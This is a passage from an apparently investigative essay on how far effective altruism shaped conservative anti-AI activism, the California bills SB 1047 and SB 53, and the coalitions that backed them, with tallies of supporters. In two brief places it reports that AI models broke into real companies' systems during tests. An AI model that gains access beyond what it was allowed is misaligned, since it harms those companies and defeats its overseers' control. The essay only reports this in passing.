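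Her denial may well be narrowly true, because nobody has shown a payment from Moskovitz to Humans First. But the group did take a loan from an organization that his grantmaker had funded. Her claim about independence is harder to accept, because Steinhauser recommended her at the start of the year after CAIS staff asked him for names, and CAIS staff incorporated the group that January.

Kremer also told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months before, and that some of her team probably still didn't. This is easy to believe, because a career organizing Tea Party bus tours and Trump rallies would have given her little contact with the movement.

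Her appointments after the relaunch also fit her account better than Schachtel's. The six new advisers and staff included:

- Cathy Latham, the Texas director, who had signed alternate ballots certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020;
- Chris Barron, a media surrogate for Trump's 2016 campaign;
- Ken Mayo, who ran field operations for Trump in the Florida primary;
- Tom Gaitens, a former Trump delegate;
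- Sarah Makin, a senior adviser in Trump's first administration.

Bull Moose had described groups that hire a few Republicans as the public face of a Democratic staff. But after April, Humans First had a mostly Republican staff and a debt to a safety nonprofit.

Some of the group's opponents do not treat Kremer as someone others control. In May, Leamer compared her to Pierre-Augustin Hulin, who led the storming of the Bastille, and said nobody was better at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes". Effective altruists who wanted someone easy to control would probably not have chosen her.

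CAIS also rejected the label, writing on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This is consistent with Hendrycks's attacks on utilitarianism, though CAIS did receive the grants. The CAIS policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, said in a personal capacity that CAIS and Humans First both wanted to keep decisions about AI from being left to an elite.

### A conservative who is an effective altruist

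At least one member of Humans First had the personal tie to effective altruism that critics alleged. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, described himself as an effective altruist, a political conservative and a member of Humans First in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a response to Sacks on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said Sacks had misrepresented the campaign, and he urged other effective altruists to fight back harder.

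Miller's actions are good evidence for part of the charge. In September 2025 he appeared on *War Room* to test arguments about AI risk on Trump supporters, then asked effective altruists which arguments worked best. He thought the movement needed to appeal to conservatives in terms of conservative values. This was close to the strategy Schachtel described, although Miller pursued it under his own name and considered himself a real member of the conservative right.

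The replies to his post suggest that he was unusual among effective altruists. One commenter called Trump's movement "basically the antithesis of all that Effective Altruism stands for" and thought the two were natural enemies. Effective altruists who wanted to infiltrate the right would have had very few conservatives in their own movement to send.

### The protesters in Kenilworth

In July 2026 Humans First held a national day of protest against data centers and invited local groups to sign up. More than 30 people came to one of the protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where CoreWeave planned a data center. They stood outside a municipal building in wildfire smoke and then marched to the site in heavy rain.

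Renee Spaziani, a local resident who helped organize the protest, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. Progressives who were thinking of coming had emailed her to ask whether Humans First supported things they opposed, such as immigration raids. Most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group except its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties.

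Spaziani had responded to a Facebook ad for the protest, but Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for the ad. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated.

Spaziani and her neighbors are tied to effective altruism at most through a coalition, because they protested alongside a group that borrowed from a donor's grantee. Their cause isn't typical of the movement either. Andy Masley, an effective altruist blogger, is known for arguing that people greatly exaggerate how much water data centers use.

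The March meeting in Manhattan was closer to what critics imagined. Spitfire News met a man there who had become interested after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about extinction from AI, and the organizers suggested that AI could kill everyone. But other people came because of concerns about entry-level jobs, surveillance or electricity bills, and an engineering student worried that AI would stop young children from learning.

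### Whether conservatives objected first

Allen's record is the clearest evidence that safety groups did not create the conservative opposition to AI, because it began before they started recruiting on the right. Bannon gave him a platform on *War Room* for five years, starting around 2021, before ChatGPT existed and about four years before his talks with CAIS. Allen told NBC that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged".

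Other conservatives had taken up the subject by the time those talks began. In May 2025 the activist Charlie Kirk predicted that job losses from AI would be a top issue in the 2028 election, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Kirk was responding to a warning from Dario Amodei, so in his case the idea came from someone with links to effective altruism. But he drew his own conclusion, that college-educated Democrats would lose their jobs first and people who worked with their hands would probably be spared.

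The state-law moratorium gave Republicans a more practical reason to object. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed an AI law to protect children. The moratorium would have undone it, and the legislature was not due to meet again for two years.

In early September 2025, speakers at the National Conservatism conference in Washington were overwhelmingly hostile to the AI industry. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of large technology companies who later sponsored AI bills, said that AI "threatens the common man's liberty", as Joe Miller (2025) reported in *AI vs. MAGA*. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies argued that beating China to advanced AI did not justify a worse future for Americans' children and grandchildren. He also suggested learning from labor unions,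 an unusual idea for that audience. Bannon closed the conference by saying he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the country, and the crowd applauded.

Geoffrey Miller, one of the fiercest speakers, called for a holy war against AI developers. He then confronted Palantir's Shyam Sankar and told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. A year later, Sankar called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind warnings about AI. Sankar could have cited Miller as an example, but that would not explain Hawley's and Toscano's views or the audience's applause.

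DeSantis was another early critic. In 2025, NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* grouped him with the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a critic of rapid AI development. His AI Bill of Rights would have barred children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. Kremer took a group to the office of Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, to demand a vote on the bill, but Perez refused. Humans First had joined DeSantis's campaign, so in that case a Republican governor influenced the organization.

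Kremer herself is a weaker example, because her work on AI seems to have begun when people connected with CAIS recruited her. She had been angry at technology companies long before that.

Schachtel more or less accepts this sequence for the best-known conservatives. He wrote that the doubts about AI held by Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck "might be fairly perceived as genuine", and that the coalition's organizers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Safety campaigners describe it similarly, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that populist anger at AI companies had given them a new opportunity. Organizing people around views they already hold is ordinary politics, and the fair objection is that CAIS should have put its name on the website.

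### Family, faith, work and Big Tech

Kremer told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves. She also spoke of the "monster of social media" in a New York Times story that the Miami Herald reprinted. Jennie DeSerio, the mother of a teenager who died, had drawn the same lesson in Utah.

Religious conservatives also object to the goal of transforming human life with AI, an objection that secular safety researchers rarely share and that a better safety plan would not resolve. Allen thinks Christians should oppose transhumanism because it implies that human inventions can supersede God's creation. A leading figure in Trump's movement told Woolf that the AI industry was engaged in one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Many effective altruists, by contrast, worry about AI but hope that a safe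 version will transform human life.

Conservatives have adapted an argument about immigration to AI's effect on work. At a debate in Dallas on 9 September 2026, Allen called a data center "this incubator for algorithmic immigrants", as Smith (2026) reported in *AI loses a Dallas debate*. His opponent was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a donor to Leading the Future. According to Novak (2026), in *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'*, Allen accused Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI of training replacements for American workers. Allen also said the "immigrants" had "already broken out and invaded other companies", apparently using the language of immigration to describe an incident that worries safety researchers, in which AI models entered real companies' systems during tests.

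Distrust of technology companies connects most of these complaints. Kremer said in a statement at the relaunch that the billionaires who had banned Trump from their platforms and silenced doubts about COVID now wanted to do as they liked with dangerous AI. People who believe that a few companies abused their control of social media have reason enough to keep those companies from controlling something more powerful, even if they have no view about superintelligence.

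The reasons overlap most with the safety movement's in a letter that Humans First released in May 2026. More than 60 Trump allies asked the president to require testing and approval of dangerous frontier models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Almost any AI safety group could have proposed this policy. The Decoder lists an official of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories, along with Steinhauser, Geoffrey Miller, Bannon, Toscano and dozens of pastors and regional activists. The safety groups probably influenced what the letter asked for, but its language was populist, with a complaint about letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public.

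### The summit and the October platform

On 15 September 2026, a day after Sankar's article appeared, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke from the same stage at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organized the event around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, drafted in New Orleans. By then, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as unions and safety groups, had endorsed the declaration.

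Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Bannon told the audience that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". They agreed that the industry had too much power but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before addressing regulation at home.

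A single movement directing both men would presumably have settled whether China was a partner or an enemy. The institute had real influence, since it gave them a stage and a common text, but it evidently couldn't get them to agree on policy. Some on the left also objected to the alliance. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and two union leaders for sharing a platform with Bannon and Kremer, whom it called part of "the fascist right".

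In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The export controls do little to distinguish the group from its supposed sponsors, because many people in AI safety support them and Dario Amodei has argued for them. The visa restrictions do more to distinguish it, because AI safety research depends heavily on foreign scientists and critics on the right have attacked people in the field for favoring open borders. The visa proposal makes much more sense coming from Trump supporters than from effective altruists.

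The administration has kept its distance from the group anyway. In August, Barron told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that the group's members had been loyal to the president "from the very beginning" and that he would come to see what his party's base wanted. A source familiar with the administration replied that nobody in Humans First had access to the White House or influence there.

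## Legislators: where their bills came from

Critics usually claim that effective altruists gave the legislators behind AI bills the idea and then wrote the text. They seldom call the legislators themselves effective altruists. SB 1047, the California frontier-model bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is the best test of the usual claim, because its author, one of its co-sponsors and several opponents have all described how it came about.

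### Scott Wiener and the San Francisco salons

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 1047, represented San Francisco, where much of the AI industry is based. In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that people he trusted from AI labs and startups had asked to talk to him about AI safety. At a series of dinners and salons, they told him their hopes and worries about AI. They also complained that the labs' safety pledges were not binding. In another interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said he had started work on the subject a year and a half earlier, which would be within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

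At least one of the people who briefed Wiener came from circles close to effective altruism. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, says someone asked its author's ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators and worked out her pitch in the car on the way. A few months later she heard that Wiener had taken it to heart. It is unclear how many guests at the salons belonged to the movement, but critics are right that Wiener learned about catastrophic risk from people who already feared it.

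In September 2023 Wiener published an "intent bill", an outline that invites comment before the real bill exists. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Dan Hendrycks's center, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Wiener then looked for organizations that could turn the outline into detailed legislation. He contacted three, which Calvin said put "technical meat on the bones". Calvin added that Wiener was "very deeply in the details" himself. Calvin had reason to praise a senator he was working with, but Wiener also says that the outline came first and was largely consistent with the later bill. If so, the main ideas were published before the three groups started drafting, although some of their staff may have talked to Wiener earlier.

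The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) named all three groups as sponsors in its public analysis of the bill.

| Co-sponsor | What it brought | Tie to effective altruism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Technical expertise and lobbying | Funding, through its parent organization |
| Encode Justice, now called Encode | Drafting help and youth campaigning | Funding, though perhaps not yet at the time |
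| Economic Security California Action | CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups | Coalition |

Encode's position is clearer here than it was in the Utah fight. Its listed supporters include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, as well as donors with no obvious link to the movement, such as the Archewell Foundation. But the list is recent, and the Omidyar Network was still Encode's main funder in 2023, so money from the movement may have mattered little when the group worked on SB 1047.

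Economic Security California Action is a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI shared widely. Astral Codex Ten jokes that the nonprofit "isn't part of our conspiracy" and says someone seems to have made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups' list.

Wiener had regulated companies long before the salons. As a San Francisco supervisor he passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, which the city repealed when it was losing in court. In the state Senate he wrote California's net neutrality law in 2018, after federal regulators dropped theirs, and later a law that makes large corporations disclose their carbon emissions. He would probably have written an AI bill eventually, but without the salons it might have been about discrimination or deepfakes.

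### How critics labeled Wiener, and his replies

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, wrote in the online magazine Pirate Wires that effective altruists had "longstanding influence" over Wiener. His article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, used the senator's housing record as evidence. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that money by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021. The grants show that Wiener and the movement's main funder had an ally in common, but not that anyone used the connection to talk to him about AI.

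Other opponents accused Wiener of working in secret. He replied in *Scaling Laws* that this was "conspiracy-brain". He said he texted a link to the outline to venture capitalists and technology executives, including people he expected to hate it, and "you could hear a pin drop". He said he also sent a draft of SB 1047 to several people who later opposed it, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. He would not name them, so outsiders can't check this. But the outline was public for months before he introduced the bill in February 2024.

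Wiener also faced the opposite charge, that large technology companies had drafted the bill for their own benefit. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* quotes his reply that they "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly".

Wiener has never accepted the label "effective altruist", but he has used it loosely. When an interviewer suggested that he belonged to a broadly defined AI safety movement, he answered that "effective altruist versus accelerationists" was a spectrum and that most people were somewhere in between. He was distancing himself from both ends, but he accepted his opponents' use of the term. Effective altruism is a movement whose work includes buying bednets, and they used its name for one side of an argument about AI.

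### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblymember who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at Palantir. His degree makes him a poor example of a legislator who knew too little about the technology to judge what advocates told him, though it isn't evidence of who drafted the act.

Opponents also attacked Bores on grounds other than effective altruism. When he ran for Congress, a PAC in the Leading the Future network spent more than $4.4 million against him, according to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay critical of the network. The PAC's ads accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because his former employer, Palantir, had worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores has said he left the company over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of the network's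 donors.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that Leading the Future describes its mission as American leadership in AI, which has little to do with deportations. Bores was seeking Democratic votes in Manhattan, where many more people would have cared about a tie to ICE than about one to effective altruism. Andrew Ng had accused safety campaigners of promoting whatever message moved the public, and the same criticism applies to these ads.

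### Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were fighting technology companies before ChatGPT existed. Hawley began investigating Google in 2017, when he was Missouri's attorney general. Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act with Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn in early 2022. In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for AI legislation that would require companies to have a license to work on advanced AI.

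Critics have better evidence of a link to the movement for Blumenthal than for Hawley. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Blumenthal's office included one of the fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, and gave the standard assurance that the senator "makes his own, independent decisions". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. His rule would apply equally to fellows funded by a technology company.

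People with ties to the movement did promote licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an effective altruist at the RAND Corporation, said he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was not final. But Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged Congress to require licenses, and the fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Someone could therefore cite the same fellow as evidence that industry had captured Blumenthal.

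People connected to the movement disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wanted Congress to deal with bias and privacy, feared that it would entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies most. Saying that effective altruists wanted licensing is too simple an explanation for the senators' plan.

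Hawley and Blumenthal were still working together on AI three years later. In September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. At the end of the month, Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

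By then AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, so the senators could have learned of the problem from those incidents rather than from philosophers. Hawley had also tried to expose AI companies to lawsuits before. In June 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed denying them the legal immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) observed that his position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

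### The argument that drafting shows control

Ball says that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, policymakers were sure they had to do something about AI but did not know what. Almost all the groups then working on AI policy, he says, drew their leaders and money from effective altruism. Legislators "not knowing any better" turned to these groups "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". On his account, this could happen without any legislator being an effective altruist or anyone lying. In Sacramento, Wiener turned to Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Ball says the center drafted Wiener's bill "in all but name".

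From the New World, a newsletter whose author also opposed SB 1047, similarly argues that safety groups could exploit a "political vacuum" because academics and companies had little reason to lobby legislatures before the bill. It says the groups replaced their original science-fiction logic with arguments about terrorism and national security once the fight began.

The argument has support. Wiener tells the story of the silence that followed his text messages to show how open he was, but it is also evidence of the vacuum. Alstott's work also seems to have persuaded people. Republican senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

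Ball also raised a legitimate question about Hendrycks's motive. While working on SB 1047, Hendrycks co-founded a startup that could have sold compliance services to the companies the bill covered. After Pirate Wires reported on the startup, he announced that he would divest, and Astral Codex Ten says he gave up about $20 million in equity. Legislators should have known about the startup from the beginning.

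Ball mistakenly treats the source of the bill's first ideas as an explanation for everything that followed. He contrasts Sacramento with Washington, where the Senate heard from more than 150 people, including safety advocates and their critics, and became calmer. But senators also heard from lobbyists. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico article, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch taking part. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once called himself "freaked out" by AI, told Politico that he would now need to know exactly what threat a law was meant to stop. It makes more sense to say that Romney and Lieu each heard an argument and found it convincing. Attributing Romney's fear to effective altruists because they aroused it would also mean attributing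 Lieu's doubts to IBM and Meta.

The newsletter From the New World defines AI safety as a blend of the effective altruist movement with older "political interests to control AI". Hawley was already interested in controlling technology companies, so this definition counts his long independent record as part of the blend. Under this definition, no record, however independent, could place a legislator outside AI safety.

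### What the amendments changed

Outside groups routinely help write bills, and in California they are called sponsors. California YIMBY sponsored Wiener's housing bill, and Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, the bill on children and chatbots. Companies also help write bills, often by asking for changes to a bill that someone else wrote. If helping to draft a bill proves control, then control can pass from one group to another before the final vote, and the evidence would be in the amendments.

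Under the version of SB 1047 that the Assembly committee analyzed in June 2024, the attorney general could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of building the model, excluding labor, for a first violation. A company that had spent $100 million could owe $10 million for an inadequate safety plan, even if nobody had been harmed.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. The company argued that AI safety was too new for the state to dictate what a good safety plan contained. It wanted the state to penalize a company before any harm occurred only if the company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a disaster, a court would count a bad plan against the company when deciding whether it had taken reasonable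 care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen developers.

On 15 August Wiener amended the bill. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division, moved its main duties to an existing agency, and made the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

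Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. In an August letter, after the amendments, it complained that the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. It also raised the whistleblower rules and the short deadlines for reporting incidents again. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes Wiener saying that the amendments "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested". Anthropic was also not the only reason for the changes. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that California's budget deficit was another reason to drop the new office.

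Anthropic has its own connections to effective altruism, which complicates the use of this example as evidence against control by the movement. Ball could reply that one part of the network was bargaining with another. But Anthropic's requests weakened the version of the bill that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had helped to write, so if the network had a single aim, it was working against itself.

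The bill originally required developers to be able to shut their models down, which is impossible once other people have downloaded copies. After complaints from the open-source community, Wiener limited the duty to models that developers still controlled. This concession is hard to attribute to effective altruists, many of whom are wary of releasing powerful models openly. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), that the August amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers.

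SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, moved further from the original. Wiener began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and waited for a report from a working group that Newsom had appointed. By Wiener's count, the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. He then added the group's recommendations on transparency. SB 53 mainly makes developers disclose what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have made them test their models and take reasonable care.

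Groups with ties to the movement stayed involved throughout. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as SB 53's sponsors. But the law also resembles a proposal from Ball. Astral Codex Ten quotes him suggesting, after the veto, that SB 1047 be broken into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. SB 53 contained two of the three. That doesn't show that Ball controlled Wiener, and a bill's resemblance to a safety group's proposals is no better evidence of control.

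### What the lack of a personal tie settles

The label "effective altruist" is wrong for a legislator with no personal tie to the movement, but the movement may still have shaped the legislator's bill. How much depends on what the legislator would have done without the movement's help.

Without the effective altruist movement, Wiener would probably not have written SB 1047 in anything like its final form. People worried about catastrophe brought him the subject, and two of the three groups that helped him draft the bill now have funding ties to the movement. Hawley would very likely have targeted AI companies anyway, since he had been targeting technology companies for years, though he might not have chosen licensing in 2023. What Blumenthal would have done depends partly on what the fellow in his office worked on, which his spokesperson declined to say.

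This kind of influence is also weaker than control. A group that controlled Wiener could have stopped him from giving up provisions it had helped write. Ten days before the August amendments, he told an interviewer that he was "not wedded" to the Frontier Model Division, and then removed it.

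## Support lists: unions and the other members of the coalitions

Far more groups supported the AI bills than helped write them. In California, legislative staff publish an analysis before a bill comes up for a vote, and it ends with the names of organizations that have registered support or opposition.

The last analysis of SB 1047 reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists 43 supporters, who look a lot like the people Garry Tan had in mind when he wrote "EA just doing EA things". Eighteen were AI safety groups, including student groups at Harvard and MIT. Another 20 were companies or investors, many of them AI startups. The other five were a council of ironworkers' unions, the Latino Community Foundation, the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, a California branch of the progressive network Indivisible, and the co-sponsor that had asked for a public computing cluster.

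SB 53 drew a different mix of supporters a year later. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists 56 entries in support, but three are versions of Encode's name, which leaves 54 supporters. AI safety groups and companies made up 25 of the 54, or 46%, compared with 38 of 43, or 88%, for SB 1047. The others included 13 groups concerned with children, schools or sexual exploitation, eight consumer, privacy and technology watchdogs, and three labor organizations.

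SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, which probably made it easier to support, but that can't be the whole explanation. Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, had offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators made it stricter, for instance by letting injured people sue, yet it supported the weaker SB 53. By then chatbots' effects on children were also in the news, and Encode had spent months campaigning alongside child-safety groups against the moratorium on state AI laws.

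### A worked count: the letter of 30 June 2025

The largest of these coalitions opposed the moratorium. On 30 June 2025, the day before the Senate struck the proposal from the budget bill, more than 130 organizations wrote to the Senate's majority and minority leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, asking them to remove it.

Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had just offered a compromise. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The coalition replied in a letter that many state laws burden AI systems on purpose, because legislators wrote them to address problems caused by algorithms. It gave the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists against AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. Because the act targets AI,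 it burdens AI more than anything else, and a company could argue in court that the exemption did not cover it. The coalition did not mention extinction or any other catastrophe in the letter.

The count below covers all 134 signatories of the letter, including the two individuals, the scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia. Each signatory is counted under its main cause, so a Christian group that fights human trafficking goes under exploitation, not religion. Groups whose names and public work did not make their main cause clear go under "other or unclear". The figures for the two California bills follow the same rules.

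| Type of supporter | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Moratorium letter, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Companies, investors and professional firms | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Children, schools and sexual exploitation | 0 | 13 | 58 |
| Consumer, privacy and technology watchdogs | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Civil rights, disability and legal aid | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Unions and worker groups | 1 | 3 | 4 |
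| Religious or conservative | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 43 | 54 | 134 |

Three AI safety groups signed the moratorium letter, making up about 2% of the signatories. They were Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules in Washington. The 32 signatories under "other or unclear" include Greenpeace, a public library in Reading, Pennsylvania, and several small foundations whose work is hard to identify. Even if all 32 were AI safety groups, such groups would make up only 26% of the signatories.

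Some of the other counts are less certain because they depend on how the groups are classified. The four religious or conservative signatories are the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for Arizona Policy, the Center for Family and Human Rights and a newsletter called Dear Christian Parent. A looser definition would add the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, formerly Morality in Media, and probably several of the groups against pornography and trafficking. Of the four labor organizations, only the American Federation of Teachers and the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers are unions in the ordinary sense. The other two are the Music Workers Alliance and Working Partnerships USA, a community organization close to the labor movement. Encode could also count as a youth group, since students founded it.

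Sorting the signatories by their ties to effective altruism takes more guesswork, because a grant may not show in a group's name or cause. One rule that favors the critics is to assume that every AI safety group has a personal or funding tie and that everyone else has only a coalition tie. By that rule, three signatories of the moratorium letter have a personal or funding tie and 131 have a coalition tie, including the NAACP, which has campaigned for the rights of Black Americans since 1909. This would miss any parents' group or think tank that took a grant from one of the movement's donors, so grant records could raise the count of three.

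By the same rule, 18 supporters of SB 1047 had a closer tie and 25 did not, though some of the 20 companies may have ties too. Someone who had seen only that list could reasonably have thought the bill was the AI safety movement's project. The mistake was to assume the same of every later fight about AI, including one in which safety groups were a tiny minority of the signatories.

Fiefia's signature is also relevant to the accusation that effective altruists recruited him for HB 286. He was publicly opposing the moratorium, and so defending states' power to regulate AI, seven months before he introduced the bill and more than six months before Encode donated to his campaign. But Encode had helped lead the letter he signed, so critics could also argue that he was in contact with the group by June 2025.

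### Why the lists are incomplete

An official support list shows who had sent the legislature a letter by a certain date, so it can be badly outdated. Legislative staff last checked the SB 1047 list on 7 October 2024, after Governor Newsom's veto. It still had the same 43 names as at the end of August, although several large organizations had since asked Newsom to sign the bill. They included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the country's best-known feminist group, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. More than 120 actors and producers, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, sent their own letter.

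In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) as a supporter, but the council was gone from the list by late August. In September, *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) still described SEIU, with nearly two million members, as a supporter. The union may have failed to renew its letter after the bill changed, or staff may have dropped it by mistake. A count based only on the final list would leave out the largest union that supported the bill.

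The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce is listed as both a supporter and an opponent of SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of SB 53 that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

Long lists can also give a false impression of breadth, and the opponents of SB 1047 had a much longer one. About 160 organizations opposed the bill, most of them startups. Tan's company, Y Combinator, wrote to the legislature on behalf of dozens of them, arguing that people who misuse language models should be responsible for the harm, not the developers. The startups were probably worried about their costs and found it convenient to let an investor write the letter. That doesn't mean Y Combinator was using them, any more than a safety group's presence on a list means it is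 using the other signatories.

Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit concerned with inclusive AI development, had wanted to support SB 1047. But in the summer of 2024 it objected that the bill dealt with long-term catastrophe instead of immediate harms, and it wanted the bill to concentrate on the public computing cluster. By August it was on the list of opponents, for much the same reason that many AI ethics researchers disliked effective altruism.

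### What unions wanted from the bills

At least three labor organizations supported SB 1047 at some point: SEIU, SAG-AFTRA and the ironworkers' council. Their reasons are not equally clear. The June 2024 analysis included arguments from two of the bill's sponsors and from a coalition of AI labs and startups, but none from SEIU. The later analyses don't give the ironworkers' reasons either. Ironworkers build large structures, which now include data centers, so fear of losing their jobs to chatbots is not an obvious motive.

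SAG-AFTRA explained its support in a letter to Newsom, saying that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" and pointing to cases in which people had used AI against its members without their consent. Many screen actors see generative AI as a threat to their livelihoods. They demanded protection from it during their 2023 strike, and the agreement that followed requires studios to get performers' informed consent and pay them before making digital replicas of them.

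SB 1047 would have done little about any of this, because it dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, far more harm than a studio would cause by copying an actor's face without permission. SAG-AFTRA championed two other bills that addressed its own concerns, and Newsom signed both. AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a studio use a digital replica in place of an actor's work, and AB 1836 requires the estate's consent for a replica of a dead performer. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

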